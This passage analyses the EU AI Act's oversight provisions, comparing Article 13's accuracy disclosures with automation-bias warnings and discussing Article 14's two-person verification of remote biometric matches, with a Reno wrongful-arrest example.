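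The evidence suggests that making overseers aware of automation bias will help less than Article 13's requirement to state what can reduce a system's accuracy. Raising awareness resembles a general warning, and Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that neither training nor instructions prevented the bias. The accuracy information can help people decide which cases to check. But it goes to the organisation that uses the system, which still has to get it to the person making the decision when they need it.

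For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the Act requires more than informing the overseer. Article 14 generally forbids anyone to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with an exception for some uses in policing, migration, border control and asylum. A second person helps only if they look at different evidence or judge the same evidence independently. In Reno, consulting a sergeant did not prevent the arrest.
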